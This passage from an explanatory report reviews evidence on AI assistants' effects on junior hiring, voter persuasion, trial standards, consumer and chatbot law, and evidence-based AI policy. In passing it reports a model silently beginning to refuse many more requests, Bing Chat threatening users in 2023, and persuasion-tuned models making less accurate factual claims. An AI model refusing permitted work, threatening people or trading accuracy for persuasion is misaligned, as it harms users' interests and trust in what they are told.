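to AI (treating 0.77 as an ordinary correlation).

Lambert and Schindler studied records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they analysed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of around 5 points in the share of new hires who were juniors. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank and was often indistinguishable from zero. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from the economist Joshua Mask, who found no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI.

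When Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the same adjustment for remote work in the payroll records, their gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used different data, from online professional profiles and advertisements. Payroll records are a better measure of who has a job, but these come from one company's clients, which tend to be large firms. Neither side has shown that the other's explanation is wrong, and Lambert and Schindler say they are not ruling out strong effects of AI.

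Both explanations could also be right. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a newsletter reply, argues that remote work split junior jobs into routine tasks that a machine could then take over. If remote work and AI eliminated jobs only in combination, no statistical method could divide the lost jobs between them.

### Denmark, where researchers can see who adopted AI

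Many people in an occupation exposed to AI may never use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, therefore compared chatbot users with non-users. They linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours, then compared how these changed for each group after ChatGPT appeared.

By December 2024, chatbots had had no detectable effect on average earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily or said they gained a lot from them. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI had declined in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut it more than others. This counts against the view that AI caused the decline, at least through the firms that adopted it.

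The survey also found spillovers that the pay records could not show. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, mostly dealing with their students' use of it. A study of the time teachers save with AI might include these teachers in its comparison group.

Newer Danish evidence suggests the opposite. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a paper from Denmark's central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with similar firms that reported no AI use. They measured how far each firm later departed from its 2021–2022 trend. Relative to the non-adopters, adopters were 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people. Adoption did not affect wages.

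The extra year of data probably accounts for part of the disagreement, but the comparisons also differ. In Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison workplaces, where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers used them anyway. Bonin and colleagues, who make no causal claim, had a cleaner comparison, but firms chose whether to adopt AI, and a firm that plans to stay small may buy AI for that reason.

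Even if AI did cause the gap, the gap would not show how many jobs the country lost. Suppose two firms with 100 staff each are both about to hire ten people. The first adopts AI and hires nobody, and the second hires all 20. The adopter then has 20 fewer staff than the other firm, but total employment is the same as it would have been without AI. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), the central bank found no clear evidence of an effect on overall employment, and one of its governors, Signe Krogstrup, takes this to suggest that people whom adopters didn't hire found work elsewhere. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also miss an effect on jobs. If every firm, with or without AI, became warier of hiring beginners because it expected AI to do their work soon, the comparison would find no gap.

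### What voters know and what they think

Assistants also answer questions about politics, where a user's beliefs affect other people through the vote. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) estimated from a survey of British adults that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election. In the paper's trials with 2,858 people, some participants researched political issues with an assistant and others searched the internet themselves.

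Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. This held even when the researchers instructed the assistant to be persuasive or to flatter. The assistant therefore made little difference to what voters knew if they would otherwise have searched the web. It would help voters who would otherwise have looked up nothing, but the trials didn't measure how many such voters there are.

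The same ability to find relevant facts makes assistants persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving money is much better evidence of persuasion than moving a slider on a questionnaire. But the effect may still be small, because "three times as effective" only compares the AI systems with the canvassers.

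An earlier study with the same lead author, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), suggests that persuading people and informing them can conflict. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. The models were most persuasive when their replies contained many factual claims, but the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

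### From a changed mind to an election result

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to voting. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a scale from 0 to 100. Most people can move four points on such a scale without changing their vote, so this doesn't mean that 3.9% of them changed sides.

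Participants also talk to the assistant because the study requires it. A campaign would have to find people willing to argue with its chatbot, and those who disagree with the campaign are the most likely to end the conversation. Effects also fade, with roughly two fifths of the initial change remaining after a month in the 2025 study of 19 models.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how persuading individuals could affect an election. In a country with a million eligible voters, suppose 5% talk to a campaign's assistant and 4% of those switch to its candidate, which makes 2,000 people. If 40% of them still support that candidate on election day and 70% of those vote, the candidate gains 560 votes from the opponent. Each switched vote changes the margin by two, so the margin moves by 1,120 votes out of 700,000 cast, or 0.16 percentage points.

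The result of that calculation depends mostly on how many people the assistant reaches. If 40% of voters consulted a general assistant that leaned the same way and had the same effect on each of them, the shift would be eight times as large, about 1.3 points, which is enough to decide a close election. No campaign would need to persuade anyone to start a conversation. The lean would also be the same for everybody, whereas the mistakes voters pick up from many friends and newspapers partly cancel out.

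If an opposing campaign responds with an equally persuasive assistant and reaches as many people, the two effects may cancel out, as they did with the polished letters, although voters could still end up better or worse informed. Evidence from ordinary campaigning suggests that election results are hard to change. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments on methods such as canvassing and mail, and their best estimate of the effect on whom Americans vote for was zero. Those experiments tested leaflets and brief visits, not extended conversations with an assistant that can respond to each objection. To find out whether assistants have a larger effect, researchers could randomly choose the districts where a campaign uses one and compare official results across districts. Those results would include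 the votes of people who never talked to the assistant.

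## How much evidence a claim should need

Most decisions about AI assistants rest on weaker evidence than a comparison of election results across districts. A school deciding whether to buy a chatbot this term can't wait for an event like an election to provide data. How much evidence a claim needs depends on the claim and on what people will do if they believe it. Medicine, consumer law and AI research all have rules about this, and some suit assistants better than others.

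### Guidelines for trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines that cover a trial from planning to publication. They rest on five principles, which a reader can treat as questions about any result:

- Construct validity: does the measure capture what the claim is about?
- Internal validity: did the assistant cause the difference?
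- External validity: which people, tasks and versions does the result apply to?
- Statistical conclusion validity: could chance explain the result, and how precise is it?
- Transparency, repeatability and verification: can outsiders check the work and repeat it?

Strength on one principle does not make up for weakness on another. For example, researchers who randomise flawlessly but count lines of code learn precisely how AI affects the amount of code written, which few people care about.

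The paper also gives a template for stating results, which names the people, the condition, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the period. "Flattering chatbots make people less willing to apologise" would become something like "Among 800 adults discussing a conflict of their own, an affirming assistant lowered willingness to repair it by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75) compared with a critical assistant, measured straight after the chat." The longer version makes it clear that the experiment had no neutral assistant for comparison.

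The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and the guidelines apply only to randomised trials. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives separate advice on benchmarks and other automated tests. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine scores easily. Its advice doesn't cover studies with people or the interpretation of results. Neither document gives guidance on using chat records to estimate rare harms, or on estimating effects on a labour market.

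### What a stricter threshold costs

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistant had no effect. The guidelines lower the threshold to 0.005 for new causal claims about AI.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas about assistants, 100 of which are true, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect.

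| Threshold | True effects detected | False alarms | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 0.005 | 80 | about 5 | about 5% |

The stricter threshold matters less if researchers mostly test good ideas. If 500 of the 1,000 ideas were true, only about 6% of the findings would be false even at a threshold of 0.05.

To keep the same 80% chance of detection, a trial needs more people. The rule of 16/d² people per group comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold. For 0.005 that number is 2.81, which gives

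people per group ≈ 2 × (2.81 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 27 / d²

or about 70% more. A trial looking for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations needs 300 people per group instead of about 180, and for an effect of 0.1 it needs 2,700 instead of 1,600.

Few teams recruit that many participants. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how AI affects human performance, and discussed 16 of those studies in detail. The median study had 110 participants. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more at the stricter threshold.

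Several well-known results would also fall short of this standard, including METR's 19% slowdown, the drop in loneliness among people who gave up AI for two weeks, and all six significant benefits of the Flourish app. The effect of flattery on people's own quarrels would meet it easily, with a p-value of about 0.0003.

Some researchers reject such thresholds. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how an AI system changes what people do, and that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for them because regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Description is valuable. For example, METR's screen recordings explained more about the slowdown than the average did. But a developer deciding whether to release a model faces a yes-or-no decision, and a detailed description of a few people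 can't show how large an effect is.

### Complete reports and certain conclusions

Medicine has separate tools for judging how well researchers report a trial and how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. CONSORT is a checklist for reporting randomised trials. Its 2020 extension, CONSORT-AI, adds 14 items for trials of medical AI, including the version of the algorithm and how people worked with it, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

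Such a checklist would help with studies of AI assistants. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that readers of model cards, the documents developers publish with a new model, often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week for the task. But the checklist doesn't measure a trial's quality, since a poor trial can be reported completely.

Many medical guideline panels use GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and observational evidence at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies are biased, inconsistent, imprecise or only indirectly relevant, or if unfavourable studies seem to be missing. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example if the effect is very large.

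Under GRADE, a reviewer might rate the Oxford trial of medical self-assessment as "low" certainty evidence on whether today's assistants help sick people choose the right care, even though the team ran the trial well. The trial starts at "high" because it was randomised, but it might lose one level because the participants only imagined being ill and another because the models date from 2024. Almost any evidence about the newest assistant is indirect under GRADE, because researchers tested an older one.

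### What a seller must be able to show

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, expects a company to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. How much evidence that takes depends on the product and the claim, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would want. Health claims need competent and reliable scientific evidence, which the FTC says generally means randomised trials in people.

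The FTC applied this rule to a chatbot in 2024. DoNotPay, an online legal service, had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the final order forbids it to advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence that this is true.

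This standard suits assistants in one important respect, because it requires more evidence where a false claim would do more damage. But it covers only what a company tells consumers. "A friend who is always there" is probably too vague to test, and OpenAI's aim of strengthening people's ability to choose states an intention rather than a result. A company that makes no claim about loneliness needs no evidence about it, even if millions of lonely people use its product.

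### What chatbot laws make operators report

Laws on companion chatbots apply whether or not the operator advertises a benefit. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issue and to describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts and for preventing chatbot responses about suicide. As enacted, the law allows nothing else in these reports, so an operator could not include what it had learned about how referred users fared.

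Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The law doesn't define these methods or require operators to report what they measure.

An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The California State Assembly's committee analysis also describes regular third-party audits with published summaries. Without the number of detected cases, the referral count is hard to interpret. If referrals double in a year, the operator may have more users, more users in distress, or a chatbot that has become better at responding.

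California changed its chatbot rules again in September 2026 with SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The law replaces SB 243's duties towards minors, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Operators that admit children must document a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* calls the law the first in the country to require independent child safety audits and annual risk assessments. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

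A risk assessment before release is a forecast, since no child has used the new version yet. An auditor can examine what happened afterwards, but only if somebody collected the data. Because the law limits children to two hours of use a day and turns off push notifications by default, researchers could compare the change in Californian children's sleep with the change among children in states that have no such limit.

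### Acting before proof

California's lawmakers set the two-hour limit without a trial showing that two hours is better than one or three. Researchers disagree about whether governments should act on so little evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticise a growing coalition that says governments should not. One article they criticise is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), in which seventeen researchers wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

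That position is narrower than the slogan "evidence-based policy" suggests, because the high standard applies only to highly committal measures, which would presumably include a ban. The same article calls for model evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring. Several of its authors have since urged governments to require more disclosure from AI companies and to protect outside researchers.

The best argument for a high standard is that a mistaken rule also hurts people, and those people are hard to count. If a government had banned therapy chatbots after the first alarming case reports, women like those the Mindsurf app helped in the Mexican trial would have gone without it, and nobody would have reported the missing benefit to an incident database. A ban can also prevent the studies that would have shown it to be a mistake.

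Casper and colleagues answer that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Harms that are easy to measure get more attention than subtle ones, and unprecedented harms leave no data until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on the tenth. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, nine safe flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. Casper and colleagues also show how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

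Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, and they accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone these. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring them to document risks, monitor use and report incidents. They see thin evidence as a reason to pass process rules, because such rules produce the missing information.

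Both sides therefore accept that weak evidence can delay a ban, and both want more monitoring. They disagree mostly about how far to trust the existing evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen researchers had business ties that their article did not disclose. A note added later says several authors have unlisted affiliations. The article should have disclosed the ties, but they don't make its argument wrong. Process rules can also fail to produce useful evidence, as SB 243's referral counts may show.

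Casper and colleagues do not say outright that companies must prove an assistant safe before releasing it. The case for putting the burden on companies is nevertheless good. They choose whether to release the product, they profit from it, and they can study it far more cheaply than anyone else. Suppose a serious harm normally affects one person in 10,000 over some period, and a new version doubles that. To detect the doubling four times out of five at the ordinary threshold, a trial needs about

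2.8² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

people in each group. No university could recruit so many, but two such groups would make up only 0.04% of an assistant with 1.2 billion weekly users.

The same figure shows why companies can't fully prove a product safe before release. Detecting such a harm requires exposing several hundred thousand people to the product, so demanding proof beforehand would amount to a ban. It would be more workable to require a staged, randomised release that the developer stops if users come to harm.

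### Should warnings face the same bar?

Claims of benefit and warnings of harm should meet the same standard of evidence when the question is what researchers know. If p-values between 0.02 and 0.05 are only suggestive evidence that the Flourish app benefits users, then a p-value of 0.028 is only suggestive evidence that giving up AI makes people less lonely.

Deciding what to do is different, because it also depends on what a mistake would cost. A precaution is worth taking if

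probability of harm × size of the harm it would prevent > cost of the precaution

If a harm would be 20 times as bad as the burden of preventing it, a probability of harm above 5% is enough to justify the precaution. A suggestive result might therefore justify a prompt to take a break, which burdens users little and is quick for a developer to remove. It would not justify closing a service that many people find helpful. Withholding a useful tool also counts as a harm in this calculation, so a warning about possible harm doesn't automatically justify a precaution.

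Strict significance thresholds can make a product look safer than it is. With 175 people per group, a trial detects a true harm of 0.3 standard deviations 80% of the time at the 0.05 threshold, but only 50% of the time at 0.005. A developer who treats "not significant" as "safe" is therefore more likely to pass under the stricter threshold. Anyone claiming safety should have to show that the confidence interval excludes any harm large enough to matter. Kirk and colleagues' trial of relationship-seeking assistants met that test for average emotional health over a month.

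### Evidence that goes out of date

Paskov and colleagues sorted the practitioners' problems into nine kinds. Most, such as contamination of the comparison group, were familiar from other fields, though AI often makes them worse. The only one they classed as native to language models is that the model can change during the study without the researchers knowing. One practitioner found that a supposedly unchanged model had begun refusing many more requests.

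If the assistant changes during a study for only some participants, the comparison between groups may be misleading. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until the study ends, through a secure research service if necessary.

Results from a fixed version still go out of date, because developers release new models and users change. A practitioner from an AI company suggested that a complete novice might gain little from AI today but much more after six months of learning to use it.

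Some findings will probably go out of date faster than others. The slowdown METR measured depended heavily on how well Claude 3.5 and 3.7 could work with a million lines of code. The effect of flattery depends more on how people respond to praise, which is unlikely to change with the next model release. This is only a guess until somebody repeats the experiment.

Comparing a new trial with an old one to check whether an assistant's effect has changed takes many participants. Suppose the effect has fallen from 0.3 standard deviations to 0.15. Researchers need about 1,400 people in each of four groups to detect the change by comparing two separate trials, each with and without the assistant. They need only two groups of about 700 if they test the old and new versions in the same trial. This is another reason for developers to keep old versions available to researchers.

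### Whose data, and whose results

Developers hold the conversation records and often study their own products, as OpenAI, Google and the makers of Flourish did. Companies do publish unwelcome results, such as Anthropic's trial of programmers learning a new library. But outsiders can't know what a company decided not to study or publish.

The guidelines for AI trials require researchers to declare who controlled the design, the analysis and the decision to publish, and to count free access to a model as support. These declarations help readers see when to be careful, but they don't provide an independent check. That requires independent researchers to have access to the data and the right to publish whatever they find. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that contracts can guarantee that right, though Paskov and colleagues add that this depends on the researchers' bargaining power.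 The same practitioner pointed out that companies already release products in stages, so an academic partner could turn a release into an experiment at little extra cost.

Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, and the practitioners they interviewed did not expect to publish three of them, for commercial or security reasons. The share of unpublished studies may be higher inside companies, since only one interviewee worked for a company.

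When teams publish only significant benefits, the published estimates exaggerate small effects. Suppose an assistant's true effect is 0.1 standard deviations and many teams test it with 100 people per group. The standard error is √(2/100) ≈ 0.14, so an estimated benefit must be at least about 0.28 to be significant at 0.05. Every published estimate would then be at least about 2.8 times the true effect. At the 0.005 threshold, estimates must reach about 0.40, four times the true effect. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but increases this exaggeration unless researchers publish their other results too.

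Preregistration helps because it shows that a study exists and what the researchers planned. For example, it lets readers see that the researchers who studied a two-week break from AI replaced their planned main analysis with another. Preregistration can't force anyone to publish, but funders and developers could, by making publication a condition of money or access. Unpublished results give society very little, which is also an ethical problem. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, argue that because field experiments affect their participants directly, researchers owe it to them to get as much scientific benefit from the work as possible.

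Even a preregistered, published trial can be a fluke, so somebody has to repeat it. According to research cited in the guidelines, only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences replicate with new data, and the new effects are typically less than half the size of the originals. If an effect reported as 0.3 is really 0.15, the repeat trial needs about 700 people per group even at the ordinary threshold. A team that planned for 0.3 and recruited 180 per group would probably miss the effect and might wrongly conclude that the first result was false.

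### Matching the evidence to the claim

The table below combines these standards with the methods researchers have used to study assistants. No regulator or standards body has adopted it. Each row gives the least evidence that would support the claim.

| Claim | Least evidence | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The model does X | Repeated tests of a named version in realistic conversations, with people checking a sample of the grades | A sentence in the developer's specification |
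| Users like X | A randomised comparison in real use that asks a random sample of users, both at first and after some weeks | Ratings from users who chose to click |
| X helps its users | A preregistered randomised trial against a stated alternative, with an outcome measured outside the conversation, repeated by a team with no stake in the result | Time spent, testimonials, or improvement without a comparison group |
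| X is safe in rare cases | A staged, randomised release large enough to detect the harm, with follow-up of users and a system for reporting incidents | A trial of a few hundred people in which nothing went wrong |
| X benefits society | Comparisons of whole groups or markets that include people who don't use the assistant, with similar results from different methods | The average benefit per user multiplied by the number of users |

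"X" can be a single behaviour or access to the whole assistant, but evidence for one doesn't apply to the other. The last row doesn't require random assignment because governments can rarely randomise a labour market. The best available substitute is agreement between methods with different weaknesses, which the studies of young workers' jobs don't yet have.

The number of people who use an assistant does not count as evidence in any row. Wilder and Zhou criticise researchers who treat a project as finished once the system is in use, before anyone has measured whether it did any good. They were writing about tools for charities and public agencies, such as one that helps a food rescue organisation dispatch its volunteers, but the same criticism applies to an assistant with a billion users if nobody has measured its benefits.
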